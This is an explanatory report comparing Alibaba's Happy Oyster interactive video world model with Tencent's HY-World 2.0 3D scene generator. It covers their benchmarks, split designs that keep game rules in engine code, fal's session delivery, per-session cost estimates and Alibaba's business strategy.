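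WorldStereo 2.0, a video generator adapted to produce widely spaced still pictures, generates the pictures along each path. It compresses each picture separately, because compressing neighbouring frames together, as ordinary video generators do, causes blur and distortion when the camera moves fast. It has the same memory problem as Happy Oyster, since two paths may pass the same door. Much like Matrix-Game 3.5 and WorldCrafter, it addresses this by using views of the rough 3D copy and earlier pictures of the same place, but its memory only has to last until the build is finished. After distillation, it needs four rounds of noise removal.

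Another model, WorldMirror 2.0, estimates the distance to every surface in the new pictures. These estimates may be on different scales, so the software corrects each picture against the rough copy:

aligned depth = γ · estimated depth + β

The software chooses γ and β separately for each picture, using only the regions where both sources look reliable. In practice, the fit uses inverse distance, which aligns nearby objects better. The corrected points become the initial splats, which the software then adjusts until they reproduce the generated pictures.

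The team had to balance detail against speed. Across ten scenes, six million splats averaged 25.18 decibels on a standard measure of picture accuracy, where higher is better. Thinning them evenly to one million lowered the score to 24.50. The final method, which adds splats in detailed areas and removes redundant ones elsewhere, reached 25.02 with 1.38 million.

Users who have several photographs or a video of a real place can use WorldMirror on its own. It reconstructs only what the camera recorded.

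### How accurate the scenes are

The most relevant test starts with one photograph of a real place. The model generates new views, the software turns them into 3D points, and the team compares those points with ones reconstructed from many real photographs. Precision is the share of generated points close to a real point, and recall is the share of real points close to a generated one. The F1 score combines the two.

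On MipNeRF360, a set of places, WorldStereo 2.0 had an F1 score of 51.27 and its fast version scored 50.52, against 42.60 for the best of four competitors. That is a clear lead, although the scores also reflect how much a model has to guess from one photograph. The team reports a lead on a second set, Tanks and Temples, but some of those numbers must be wrong, because an F1 score can't be higher than the average of precision and recall. The table gives one competitor, SEVA, a precision of 33.59, a recall of 35.34 and an F1 score of 36.73. The fast WorldStereo's numbers have the same problem.

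The team also tested camera control with 100 pictures and difficult paths. WorldStereo 2.0's rotation error was 0.492, about a seventh of the 3.481 for Tencent's WorldPlay. The comparison favours WorldStereo, which is given its whole path in advance and a 3D guide, while WorldPlay is built to react to a user. WorldStereo's figure comes from a version without the memory features.

WorldMirror 2.0 improved most over the previous version on high-resolution images. On one set of indoor scenes, its average error at high resolution was 0.037, down from 0.079. The HY-World team writes that accuracy holds or improves on every benchmark when the resolution goes from medium to high, but on another indoor set the error rises from 0.039 to 0.046.

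The closest commercial product is Marble, from the American company World Labs, which also produces stored scenes made of splats. The report's abstract describes HY-World 2.0's results as comparable to Marble's, and a later chapter says they are better in detail and consistency. The evidence is a set of side-by-side pictures that use Marble 1.0 as it was on 30 March 2026, with no scores and no count of how many scenes the team tried. The pictures suggest that the two products do the same job, but they aren't enough to show which does it better.

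### Getting a scene into Unity or Unreal

CnTechPost's *Tencent open-sources HY-World 2.0 to turn text into playable 3D worlds* (2026) appeared on launch day, but its headline was premature. According to the model's download page, Tencent's *HY-World 2.0* (2026), the company released only WorldMirror, the report and some of the code that day. The panorama generator followed on 11 May and the rest of the text-to-world system on 18 May. Until then, developers could reconstruct a place from their own photographs, but they couldn't run the whole text-to-world system on their own machines.

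Generating a scene with HY-World 2.0 takes powerful hardware, since the main panorama generator has about 80 billion parameters and WorldStereo has about 17 billion. Displaying a finished scene takes much less, and Tencent says consumer graphics cards can do it in real time.

Tencent may restrict where its "open source" models can be used. The licence for its image generator, HunyuanImage 3.0, excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea (Tencent, 2025). HY-World 2.0 has its own terms, which may differ, so a studio in one of those places should check them before building on the model.

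Tencent says the scenes can be imported into Unity, Unreal Engine, Blender and the robot simulator Isaac Sim, but its download page doesn't give the steps. Unity and Unreal can use meshes directly, while splats generally need a plug-in. The developer usually loads the splats and the mesh at the same position and scale, hides the mesh and turns on its collisions, then adds a character with gravity and walking controls.

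Lighting is harder to change than the phrase "fully editable" on Tencent's page suggests. Each splat in HY-World 2.0 has one fixed colour from every direction. The team chose this because colours in generated scenes barely changed between viewpoints, and because letting them vary with direction produced odd colours. As a result, sunlight and shadows are part of the splats' colours. If a designer turns day into night, the sunny side of a wall will still look sunny until somebody recolours it.

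### Whether Happy Oyster is 3D

Happy Oyster outputs video, and fal documents no way for developers to request a mesh, splats or distances within the scene. A studio that needs 3D files for Unity should therefore not count on getting them from Happy Oyster.

A hidden 3D memory, if the model has one, would help users only by making the video more consistent. But the video follows the rules of perspective well enough for software to estimate the camera's path from it.

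This suggests a way to get a 3D scene out of Happy Oyster. WorldMirror 2.0 accepts ordinary video, so a user could record a walk, choose frames from the replay and reconstruct the place. Processing 128 frames takes under six seconds on four H20 GPUs. It might work for a short walk down an empty street, but the result would contain only the surfaces visible in the video, and the method works best when nothing moves. If a window changed shape between two visits, WorldMirror would have to reconcile both shapes, and a person walking past would probably leave a smear.

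### One courtyard in both products

Suppose a game studio enters the same prompt into both products: a castle courtyard at dusk, with a well in the middle and three guards on patrol.

Happy Oyster takes up to two minutes to build the world. If the designer has chosen Adventure, they then walk into the courtyard. The guards may already be moving, and one may turn to look at the designer, although nobody has animated them or written a patrol route. When the designer turns away and back, there may now be four guards, or the well may have lost its roof.

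In Directing, the designer can type that a storm breaks and the guards run for cover, although it may take two attempts. The designer can't also walk around freely in the same session. *Hy-Nomas* (Tencent Hy Visual Generation Team, 2026), a paper on a competing model, says Happy Oyster uses separate models for text and camera control.

HY-World 2.0 takes twelve minutes to produce a courtyard in which nothing moves. The guards would most likely look like statues, because the panorama captures each of them in one pose and the splats can't record movement. They might also be blurred if WorldStereo drew a guard differently on two camera paths. The HY-World team does advertise "character support", but this means a user can steer a character through the finished scene.

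A sensible designer would therefore leave the guards out of the prompt and add them later as separate 3D models. Tencent promotes generating those models too, and TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy3D 3.6 for professional 3D asset generation* (2026) reports on a November update to its generator for individual objects. Somebody still has to give each guard a skeleton and a walking animation, then program the patrol. A game engine can use the extracted mesh to calculate where the guards can walk. A storm would need its own rain, sound and code, and a programmer would have to make the guards run for cover.

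| | Happy Oyster | HY-World 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the studio has at the end | Replay videos, an opening picture and a link to the saved world | Splats, a mesh, a point cloud and the panorama |
| The well on a return visit | May have changed | Identical |
| Moving the well two metres | Ask for it, and risk other changes | Select it and move it, then repair the ground |
| The guards | The model moves them | The studio adds and animates them |
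| An unplanned storm | Type it and see | Build and program it |
| One more minute of play | 1,440 new frames at 24 per second | Ordinary graphics on the player's device |

Tencent says displaying a finished scene costs roughly nothing. That is fair for AI computing, but it leaves out the animators and programmers who have to make things in the courtyard move and respond.

Storing a scene with HY-World 2.0 saves computing time when many people use it for a long time, but wastes it when a designer throws most of the scenes away. The following comparison assumes that Happy Oyster occupies as much hardware while it runs as HY-World 2.0 does while it builds. If a hundred testers each spend half an hour in the courtyard, Happy Oyster has to generate 50 hours of video, while HY-World 2.0 builds the scene once, in twelve minutes. If a designer wants a one-minute look at each of twenty different courtyards,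 Happy Oyster generates 20 minutes of video after builds that take at most 40 minutes in total, while HY-World 2.0 needs almost four hours.

### How far the two products compete

Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, announced their world models on the same day, which gave the press an obvious reason to present the systems as rivals. Bloomberg's headline described Alibaba as moving onto Tencent's turf. Build Fast with AI (2026), which covered the releases together, reports that they came within hours of each other, with no evidence of coordination.

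The two products do compete for game designers with rough ideas to test. Alibaba suggests Happy Oyster for trying out game concepts, and Lin's article *Tencent’s HY-World 2.0 moves AI beyond video into editable 3D worlds* lists prototyping game levels among Tencent's intended uses. Once the idea is settled, the choice depends mostly on what the project needs. HY-World 2.0 suits a team building a level, which needs files that its engine can load, while Happy Oyster suits a director making an interactive drama, who needs moving characters. A studio could also use both, trying out a setting in Happy Oyster and then building it with HY-World 2.0.

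HY-World 2.0 compares its finished scenes with Marble's, not with Happy Oyster's. It also uses an Alibaba model, Qwen3-VL, to pick out landmarks for WorldNav.

Tencent's real competitor to Happy Oyster came in October. *Hy-Nomas* describes an interactive video model with eight billion parameters that accepts typed instructions and camera commands in the same session. For example, a user could walk up to some guards, type an instruction for them to draw their swords, and keep walking. Tencent has released the model's weights and code.

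The paper also tests Hy-Nomas against Happy Oyster. In 60 scenarios with two to six instructions each, trained annotators preferred Hy-Nomas for following the instructions in 65% of comparisons, with the rest split between ties and wins for Happy Oyster. They preferred it for believable physics in 45%, still more often than they preferred Happy Oyster. In one scenario, the instructions were to pick up an apple and put it on a plate. Hy-Nomas showed the whole movement, while Happy Oyster jumped between views without clearly showing the apple being grasped. Hy-Nomas had a smaller advantage in camera control. The two were about equal at remembering places, and both were behind Genie 3 in that respect.

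Tencent designed and ran this test, and it gave any model that needed an opening picture one generated by Hy-Nomas. That could have helped Hy-Nomas, since the other models had to continue from a picture in its style. But a lead this large in following instructions is hard to explain by the opening picture alone.

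## Adding game rules to generated video

A film scene only needs to show a hand putting an apple on a plate. A game may also have to record that the player has the apple, that it restores ten points of health, and that nobody else can take it.

Most games keep a record of this kind, containing the score, each character's health and inventory, and the conditions for winning. The software saves the record so that players can continue later, and in a multiplayer game everyone has to share the same one. The values must be exact, since a single health point can decide whether a player loses. Many never appear on screen, such as whether a closed bag contains a key.

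Roblox (2026), the online game company, argues that a video world model can't reliably manage several players over a two-hour session, and calls current models "guided dreams". Roblox has a commercial interest in conventional game software, but researchers describe the same weakness. *AnyGameRenderer* (2026) calls such models strong simulators, but says it is hard to make them keep exact counts, follow scripted events and apply rules that last several minutes.

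### Ten coins in a train yard

One prompt in Heyn's guide describes a runner in a train yard with golden coins floating above the tracks. Suppose a developer adds that the player wins after collecting ten coins and that a counter shows the total.

Suppose a runner in a generated game has seven coins and jumps through another. The model should remove the coin from the picture and change the 7 to an 8. A model that only predicts frames has no separate variable for the total, so it has to predict the new digit as part of the picture, just as it predicts the ground. It may well get the digit right, because coins and counters usually behave this way in game footage.

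If the runner only grazes the coin, the coin might vanish without the counter changing. A smudged 8 on the counter might become a 3 in the next chunk. If the runner returns to a stretch of track after the frames that showed him taking its coins have left the cache, the coins could reappear and he could collect them again. Without a counter on screen, a model that keeps only the last few seconds cannot recover the total.

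Even rare mistakes add up. If a model had a 98% chance of handling each coin correctly, independently of the others, it would handle ten coins without an error in 82% of games and a hundred coins in 13%.

Ordinary code needs two rules:

if the runner touches coin k and taken(k) = 0, set taken(k) = 1 and add 1 to the score

if the score is 10, end the game

A second touch adds nothing, because taken(k) is already 1. The rules work the same way when the coin is off screen. The program can save both values to a file.

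### Rules in code, pictures from a model

Several research groups now keep rules like these in code and use a video model only for the picture. *AgentGarten* (2026), which builds worlds for AI agents, describes a division that comes to this in simplified notation:

s(t+1) = F( s(t), a(t) )

c(t) = H( s(t), camera(t) )

o(t) ~ R( earlier frames, c(0), …, c(t), opening picture, text )

The state s is the game's record, and a is what the players do. F is the game code. H draws a crude picture, c, of what the camera can see. R is the video model, or renderer, which turns the crude pictures into the finished frame o.

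In Happy Oyster, the user's action goes to the model that generates the frame. In this design, the action goes only into F, and F doesn't use the generated frames. So a badly drawn coin can't change the score directly, though it can make the player jump at the wrong moment.

Skywork's earlier Matrix-Game models left the game's state to the video model. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) puts health, inventory, collisions and quest progress in a game engine, which also keeps track of objects that leave the screen.

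### A harvest race in Zing-1.0

SeedLeap.ai, the developer of Zing-0.5, made the same change in November 2026. *Zing-1.0* (2026) demonstrates the new system with a 30-second contest in which the player and a computer-controlled opponent drive combine harvesters through a wheat field, and whoever cuts the larger area wins.

A coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests programs, built the race from a short description. The asset library had no harvester, so the agent made one from simple shapes and gave it the library's controls for wheeled vehicles.

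During the race, the player's commands go to WorldKit, SeedLeap's game engine. It updates the world 60 times a second, calculating how the harvesters move and whether they hit anything. It also divides the field into one-square-metre cells. At each update, it finds the cells whose centres lie under a harvester's cutter and, following the coin rule, gives credit only for those that nobody has cut.

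WorldKit then draws the player's view in plain shapes and colours, without realistic materials or shadows. This "proxy video" is the renderer's control signal. It shows where everything is and how it moves, and each subject keeps the same colour throughout. The renderer also receives a text description and separate reference pictures of the scene and its subjects, but not the key presses.

SeedLeap adapted its renderer from MiniMax-H3, an existing video generator. Part of the training used pairs of videos, one with its appearance reduced to simple shapes and one with the full picture, so the model learned to produce the full picture from the shapes. In use, the renderer generates eight or nine frames at a time with two rounds of noise removal. It caches each finished chunk during the first round of the next chunk, which avoids a separate run of the network.

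The renderer can change materials, lighting and visual style. SeedLeap showed the same drive through Shanghai in summer anime, Chinese-inspired and felt styles. A player can also type an event during the game, but this changes only the picture. If the player asks for a bridge over a river, one may appear, but the character can't cross it because it doesn't exist in WorldKit. The team acknowledges the problem of players trying to pick up objects that exist only in the generated picture.

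### What SeedLeap's tests found

Zing-1.0 generated 23.82 frames per second at 832 by 480 pixels, using three data-centre chips (one H200 and two H100s) to serve one session at a time. In a session of 15,921 frames with 18 changes of reference pictures, it averaged 20.40 frames per second, too slow for 24-frame-per-second video. The timing stops when the frames are ready to leave the server, so a player would also have to wait for the network.

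The engine passed its tests. Identical commands produced matching movements in five repeated runs, and a character who kept walking into a wall did not pass through it. One complete harvest race ended with 291 square metres for the player and 187 for the opponent. These results mainly confirm that game code still works when a video model generates the picture.

A game needs the generated picture to match its record. In a museum scene, a cat pressed a button that lowered a barrier and switched on a light. When the cat returned after touring the galleries, the barrier was still down and the light was still on. The picture stayed consistent here, but this is only one recorded example.

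SeedLeap tested the renderer on video editing, where it averaged 3.90 out of 5 on short clips and 3.44 on videos of about a minute. The best competing live editor averaged 3.60 and 3.30. On the longer videos, the renderer scored lowest for changing the background (2.90), removing objects (2.93) and adding them (3.01). Those tests requested each edit in text, whereas in a game a collected coin would disappear from the proxy video. The scores therefore don't measure how often the renderer would keep drawing a coin that the code had removed.

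*Zing-1.0* explains how such a mismatch could grow. Each chunk depends on both the proxy video and the earlier generated frames. If the renderer has drawn a wall slightly out of place, the two conflict. Continuing from the earlier frames can make the error worse, while a sudden correction makes the picture jump.

### VAST's open release

The Chinese company VAST had released a system with the same division of labour in October. It pairs a renderer called EdenLive with EdenGolem, a set of instructions that helps coding agents build simple 3D games. ifanr's *从一句话到一个能玩的世界，VAST 把整条链路开源了* (2026), an enthusiastic report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a fighting game. When the player kicks, the game program calculates whether the kick lands, subtracts health and draws the fighters in grey. EdenLive then generates the finished picture.

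| | Zing-1.0 | EdenLive |
|---|---|---|
| Game rules | SeedLeap's WorldKit | A program of the developer's choice |
| Layout and movement | Proxy video from WorldKit | Proxy video or other footage |
| Appearance | Separate pictures of scene and subjects, plus text | A finished first frame, plus text |
| Picture size | 832 × 480 | 720p |
| Frames per second | 23.82 | Over 24 |
| Hardware | One H200 and two H100s | One RTX 5090 |

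Zing-1.0's separate reference pictures should help when a character who wasn't in the first frame appears. EdenLive costs less. VAST's speed figure is for its five-billion-parameter version, which is the same size as ABot-World-0. ABot-World-0 reached 16 frames per second on the same desktop card.

VAST also tested how well renderers follow a reference video, which is closer to what a game requires. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash compared videos from different renderers in 45 long cases, without knowing which system had made them. The larger EdenLive model scored 1704, about 200 points above AgentGarten. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 76% of comparisons between the two. The ranking shows which renderer follows its input better, but a developer would still need to know how often the video fails to show a hit or a missing coin.

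### The price of each design

The strongest reason to learn everything in one model is that nobody has to anticipate what the player will do. A Happy Oyster user can ask for a robotic dinosaur without a programmer writing rules for it, and the same model can generate the people running away. In a split system, somebody has to program every event that should affect the game. *Zing-1.0* rates both designs "high" for events typed during play, but that rating is too high for its own split system, where the dinosaur couldn't reduce the player's health.

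Coding agents reduce the programming work. In another SeedLeap test, an agent built a collection course from a one-paragraph description, fixed two errors without help and ran a playtest that reached all eight targets. But the agent relied on characters, cameras and controls that people had prepared.

This work lets developers debug the game. If the score is wrong, a programmer can read the record, repeat the same commands and find the faulty rule. With a single model, the programmer can change the prompt or retrain the model, but neither guarantees that the mistake won't come back. The split also lets developers test the game's look separately. *AgentGarten* points out that they can re-render a recorded run from another camera or in another style without changing what happened.

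A shared engine helps keep competition fair. If two runners reach the last coin at the same time, the engine can award it to one of them, while two separate video sessions might award it to both. In *Magpie* (2026), another split system, the player's device sends commands and displays video but can't change the game's record, which also makes cheating harder.

Agora-1, a research preview from the startup Odyssey, simulates the Nintendo 64 shooter GoldenEye for four players, according to The Decoder's *Agora-1 turns the N64 classic GoldenEye into a playable AI simulation*. Odyssey's *Agora-1* describes a world model that keeps one explicit state for all players and generates each player's view separately. Odyssey says two earlier multiplayer models struggled to stay consistent when players lost sight of one another.

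On present evidence, the split is the safer choice for a race or a fight. SeedLeap and Skywork both moved to it after building single-model systems, which supports this view. An interactive drama may have nothing to count, so its director would give up much freedom for reliability that the story doesn't need.

### What a developer would have to add to Happy Oyster

Happy Oyster's interface, as fal documents it, covers the video session but not the rules of a game.

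| Game function | What the interface offers | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and actions | Commands in Adventure | Any limits, such as ammunition |
| Story events | Typed instructions in Directing | A check that the event appeared |
| Score, health, inventory | Nothing | The records, and a way to update them |
| Winning and losing | A command to end the session | The conditions and the result |
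| Saved progress | A saved world and replay videos | A save file, and a way to restore the scene |
| Several players | A world that others can enter in their own sessions | A shared session and shared state |

The developer's code can easily keep score, but it also has to detect what happened in the world. The interface returns video and session information, but not the character's position or a list of objects. The code can enforce a time limit with just a clock, but to count coins it would have to run image-recognition software on the video. That software would also count any coin that Happy Oyster wrongly brought back.

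Making the video reflect the game's rules is also difficult. Happy Oyster's documented inputs don't include a live proxy video, so it can't directly replace EdenLive. A developer could instead send text, as in *GameDirector* (2026), which keeps the rules outside the video model and turns their results into prompts. In tests on three games, this approach improved the quality of boss characters' actions by more than 39.9% over single-model systems.

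A developer's code could reduce a guard's health to zero and then send Happy Oyster the instruction "the guard falls". But Happy Oyster failed to make almost half of the visible changes requested in StreamAV-Bench, so the guard might keep fighting with no health left. This method also works only in Directing mode, where the player can't walk around freely.

A drama in which the player makes choices by pressing buttons would suit the interface better. If the player chose to lie to a detective, the developer's code could record the lie, add a point of suspicion and send the next instruction. The record would come from the button press, so it would stay correct even if the detective's expression didn't change.

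## Access, delivery and price

Alibaba has widened access to Happy Oyster in stages since April, but it does not appear to have opened the model to every developer. The American platform fal no longer sells access to it.

### From a waiting list to a limited test

Alibaba launched Happy Oyster on 16 April 2026, only through an early-access programme on its Chinese website, according to Mo's *Alibaba Launches HappyOyster, a World Model Product for Real-Time Immersive Creation*. Version 1.0 followed on 17 June, with Wandering renamed Adventure. 新智元 reported that day that people could register on the Chinese site with a phone number and would get free credits each day they logged in. It didn't say whether foreign phone numbers work.

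In June, Alibaba expected to open a programming interface for developers in early July. It opened on 19 July, when Alibaba Cloud put version 1.0 on Model Studio, its platform for selling access to AI models.

HappyOyster 1.0 had a limited release. Articles from two business outlets, 第一财经's *阿里云百炼正式上线HappyOyster 1.0* (2026) and 证券时报's *HappyOyster 1.0来了，现已登陆百炼，开启灰测*, called it a 灰测 (literally "grey test"), in which a company lets in some customers before a general launch. IT之家 reported that the test was for businesses and developers. None of the three outlets explained how to apply, how many customers Alibaba would accept or when the test would end.

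Alibaba also supplied development kits (packages of ready-made code) for Android, iOS and the web. The kits handle the live connection, the video display and the user's commands, so developers can put a Happy Oyster world inside a phone app without writing the code for these themselves. fal's documentation had covered only browsers.

Happy Oyster was hard to find in Model Studio's public documentation. In August, the video section of Alibaba Cloud's documentation index did not list it and recommended HappyHorse and Wan, which make finished clips. Alibaba may have been sending instructions directly to the customers in the test. As of early December, Alibaba did not appear to have announced a general release on Model Studio or a version after 1.0.

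### fal's short-lived service

For developers outside China, fal was the clearest way to access Happy Oyster. It listed the model by 24 July, and Heyn introduced the model as the first playable world model on the platform. By 2 November, fal had added a notice to its developer documentation that it no longer supported the model. The notice gives no date or reason for ending support.

On 23 November, Heyn's guide still described Happy Oyster as available on fal. The notice is more credible, because it appears on the page developers would use to connect, and companies often leave old marketing articles unchanged. fal is still interested in world models. In early December, fal's *World Model Accelerator* was inviting companies to run their world models on fal's chips and sell them through its gallery, but it didn't mention Happy Oyster.

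fal's agreement with Alibaba may have ended, or too few customers may have paid. There is one sign that the service was provisional from the start: fal's documentation describes the system that kept track of sessions as "temporary" and limited to a single running copy of fal's program. That would have made it harder to serve many users, but fal could have rebuilt it, so it doesn't explain the decision to stop.

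A Model Studio account outside China may not give access to Happy Oyster. Alibaba Cloud runs the platform in several regions, including Singapore, each with its own access keys and list of models. The July reports don't name the regions where Happy Oyster is available, so a foreign developer would have to ask Alibaba before planning a product around it.

Developers who had already built something on fal could keep their prompts, opening pictures and replay videos, but they would need Alibaba's help to enter their saved worlds again. The worlds were on other companies' servers, and fal documented no way to download one and run it elsewhere.

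Developers who move from fal to Model Studio might be able to reuse some of their code. On Model Studio, as on fal, the developer's server manages the worlds while a kit on the user's device handles the live video. fal's instructions also used a browser kit with Happy Oyster's name on it, which suggests that fal had added its own layer on top of Alibaba's service. If so, developers would mainly have to rewrite their server code.

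### How a session reaches the browser

fal's documentation is still the most detailed public description of how Happy Oyster delivers video. Suppose a developer has put the detective city on a website. The developer's server sends the prompt to fal, along with a permanent key that identifies the developer's account, and waits for the build to finish.

When a visitor presses "play", the server requests a session from fal. The reply contains the address of the "world engine", which generates the video, along with a ticket and a token. The ticket starts the visit and works only once. The token is a temporary password, and the browser needs a valid one for as long as the video runs.

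The server sends the browser these details but not the permanent key. Anyone can inspect the code a website sends to a browser, so a visitor who found the key there could start sessions at the developer's expense. Alibaba Cloud's *Generate a temporary API key* gives the same reason for using temporary tokens on Model Studio, where they last 60 seconds, leaving a thief little time to use one.

The browser kit then uses the ticket and token to connect directly to the world engine, which Alibaba presumably runs. The video and the visitor's commands don't pass through the developer's server, so the developer doesn't have to pay to relay the video, which also takes a shorter route to the visitor.

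fal advertises a delay of under 50 milliseconds for world models on its own chips. That figure probably never applied to Happy Oyster, because fal handled the requests around each session and not the video itself. The delay would have depended on how far the visitor was from Alibaba's engine, and fal's documentation doesn't give its location.

Once the visit has started, the browser receives an identifier for it, which the developer's server reports to fal. This lets fal end the visit if the visitor disappears. Two tasks then repeat until the visit is over:

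- The server sends fal a short signal, called a heartbeat, about every five seconds. If the signals stop for too long, the session expires.
- The server requests a new token before the old one runs out, and the browser switches to it without interrupting the video.

Because the server sends the heartbeats, they don't prove that anybody is still watching. fal's sample code sends them on a simple timer. If the visitor closed the laptop and the developer hadn't written code to detect this, the server could keep sending heartbeats and buying tokens with nobody watching.

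At the end, the browser stops the visit, the server closes the session, and the system puts together the replay.

### What ten minutes might cost

Alibaba and fal don't appear to have published a usable price for Happy Oyster. On 24 July, fal listed it at "$0 per compute seconds". The zero was more likely a placeholder than a free launch offer, because fal told developers in its documentation that it would bill them for tokens.

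Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* doesn't show what Happy Oyster costs. The June version came out before Happy Oyster joined Model Studio, and its rates for language models, such as 36 yuan per million tokens of output, can't be converted into a price per minute of video. 新智元 didn't report how much playing time the consumer site's free credits provide.

The closest published comparison is another live video model on fal. According to fal's *Lucy 2*, that model costs $0.02 for each second streamed:

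600 seconds × $0.02 = $12

Happy Oyster could cost more or less than that, because the two models do different work and a company can set a price well above or below its costs.

fal's billing method would also have affected the total. It charged for a token's full duration when it issued the token, even if the visitor left early. Its main instructions therefore recommended short tokens, and the example requested 60 seconds at a time. But the command for renewing a token had a default of 1,800 seconds, and a note beside it advised developers to choose the maximum.

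This contradiction could have been expensive. If a visitor left after 70 seconds, a developer who had bought two 60-second tokens would pay for 120 seconds, or $2.40 at the Lucy 2 rate. With the renewal command left at its default, the developer would pay for 1,860 seconds, or $37.20.

Developers pay for some unused time if tokens overlap, even when the tokens are short. If the server renewed each 60-second token ten seconds early, a ten-minute visit would take 12 tokens, so the developer would pay for 720 seconds and use 600. fal's documentation doesn't mention refunds for unused time or for a visit in which the video never arrived.

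### What the chips cost

The cost of renting chips gives a rough idea of what such a service has to spend. For one session, it is

cost = N · p · h / u

where N is the number of chips the session occupies, p is the price of one chip for an hour, and h is the length of the session in hours. The last term, u, is the share of the rented time in which the chips are serving somebody.

In April, fal published a list price and a lowest price for each kind of chip. The table shows what a ten-minute session would cost at those prices if the chips were never idle. The last row is for the hardware that SeedLeap used to run one session of Zing-1.0.

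| Hardware | List price per hour | Ten minutes at list price | Ten minutes at lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | $4.50 | $0.75 | $0.42 |
| One B200 | $7.99 | $1.33 | $0.92 |
| One H200 and two H100s | $15.00 | $2.50 | $1.33 |

Idle time raises these figures. A customer who orders a finished clip can wait a few minutes for a free chip, but someone who wants to explore a virtual city expects it to start at once, so the company has to keep spare chips ready for busy periods. If its chips were in use only half the time, the session in the last row would cost $5.00 at list price.

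Happy Oyster's cost could be quite different. It produces more than twice as many pixels per second as Zing-1.0, which suggests a higher cost unless the model generates a smaller picture that Alibaba then enlarges. But Alibaba has its own data centres and may pay less than fal's customers do. It could also serve several users with one chip if its model is efficient enough.

### Paying for every minute

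When someone plays an ordinary console game, the console draws the picture, and the player pays for the console and its electricity. The publisher may have to run servers for online play, but a hundred hours of a single-player game cost the publisher hardly more than one hour.

Data-centre chips have to generate every second of play in Happy Oyster. On the hardware in the table's last row, a hundred hours for one player would cost $1,500 at list price, even with no idle time. A second player in the same saved world would cost as much again, because the two take different routes and need different video.

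Game-streaming services also pay for each minute, since they run ordinary games in data centres and send the picture to the player. But a game engine can usually draw a frame with much less computing than a large video model needs to generate one. Replays are cheap because a million people can watch a recorded walk through the detective city without the model generating any more video.

A company could avoid the cost of running a world model by letting players run it on their own chips, as they can with ABot-World-0, but Alibaba has offered Happy Oyster only as an online service.

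Failed attempts also add to the price. If a director wants five changes and each attempt takes 30 seconds, the video would run two and a half minutes with no failures and cost $3.00 at the Lucy 2 rate. At Happy Oyster's 51.8% success rate in StreamAV-Bench, retrying each change until it worked would raise the average cost to about $5.80.

fal sold each token for a fixed period. Its documentation doesn't say that the time stopped when the user paused the video, so someone who paused for five minutes to decide what should happen next may have paid for those five minutes too.

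## Alibaba's business case against Tencent in games and content

The description of Happy Oyster as an attack on Tencent came mostly from reporters, including those at Bloomberg and CnTechPost. Alibaba itself presented the product as a tool for people who make films, dramas and games. Wallstreetcn also described it as competing directly with Tencent and Google, but said Alibaba still had to work out how to sell the model on a large scale.

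In August, four months after the launch, Alibaba agreed to sell its whole stake in its games company, Lingxi Games, to the private equity firm Trustar Capital. TechNode's *Alibaba reportedly seeks sale of gaming unit Lingxi Games* (2026) had reported in June that Alibaba was looking for a buyer at a valuation starting from $1.03 billion. Business Standard's *Alibaba to sell its gaming arm for $1.5 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, put the sale price at $1.5 billion or more, while China Economic Review's *Alibaba to sell Lingxi Games for more than $2 BN* (2026) cited Reuters for a price above $2 billion.

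Lingxi's biggest earner is Three Kingdoms: Strategy Edition, an online strategy game made with the Japanese company Koei Tecmo. Lingxi's chief executive, Zhou Bingshu, told staff that Alibaba was selling the studio to focus on its strategic priorities. The sale makes more sense if Alibaba wants to sell AI to game makers than if it plans to compete with Tencent as a publisher, because Alibaba is giving up its main studio, where it could also have tested Happy Oyster on a real project. The sale might help Alibaba win customers, since a studio may be more willing to upload unreleased artwork to a supplier that doesn't publish competing games.

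### From Token Hub to Token Foundry

Alibaba formed Alibaba Token Hub in March 2026 under its chief executive, Eddie Wu. Tokens are the small pieces of data that AI models process, and AI companies often charge by the token.

The team behind Happy Oyster had already made HappyHorse, which generates finished video clips. According to Wallstreetcn, Alibaba introduced HappyHorse about a week before Happy Oyster and said the earlier model had topped several global leaderboards. The team's background in video doesn't suggest that Happy Oyster originated in a games business.

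In June, Alibaba merged its Tongyi model unit with a research group called Future Life Lab to create Token Foundry, which Wu runs directly. *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that Zheng Bo brought HappyHorse and Happy Oyster into the new unit. *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (Chen, 2026) described the change as putting Wu at the centre of Alibaba's AI strategy. Happy Oyster changed units less than two months after its launch but stayed close to the company's top management.

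Alibaba doesn't appear to have published a sales target for Happy Oyster or for ATH. Its group target is $100 billion a year from cloud computing and AI within five years, which Wallstreetcn put at about five times the level in April. In the September quarter, the two divisions that cover this work had revenue of 61.0 billion and 4.4 billion yuan. At that rate, they would earn about $39 billion a year, so their revenue would have to grow to about 2.6 times its present level to reach the target. The gap may be larger, because the cloud division also sells to other parts of Alibaba and the target may not count those sales.

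The smaller division, AI Labs and Applications, contains the model laboratories and the Qwen apps for consumers and office workers, according to Alibaba's June-quarter results, *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026). The division probably bears Happy Oyster's development costs, although sales through Model Studio may count as cloud revenue. The division's revenue grew 51% in the September quarter, 证券时报 reported, but its loss also grew, according to SmartArena's *Alibaba zvýšila štvrťročné tržby o 10 %, cloud o 53 %* (2026).

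Alibaba also has less cash to spare than its growth suggests. It spent 50.5 billion yuan on capital investment in the quarter, 60% more than a year earlier, and its free cash flow was negative 34.5 billion yuan, 第一财经 reported. Chief financial officer Xu Hong said the company wanted to return to positive free cash flow as soon as possible. Meanwhile, the amount of computing power that cloud customers rent is growing rapidly. If Happy Oyster runs on chips that those customers could use, each session has to earn more than the rent Alibaba gives up.

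### What the two companies earn

Tencent is far ahead in games. These figures are for July to September 2026.

| | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 271.5 billion yuan | 207.3 billion yuan |
| Games | No separate division | 66.5 billion yuan |
| Film and video | No separate division | Part of 98.3 billion yuan from value-added services, which also include games |
| Cloud | 61.0 billion yuan | Part of 63.7 billion yuan from financial technology and business services |
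| AI laboratories and apps | 4.4 billion yuan | No separate division |

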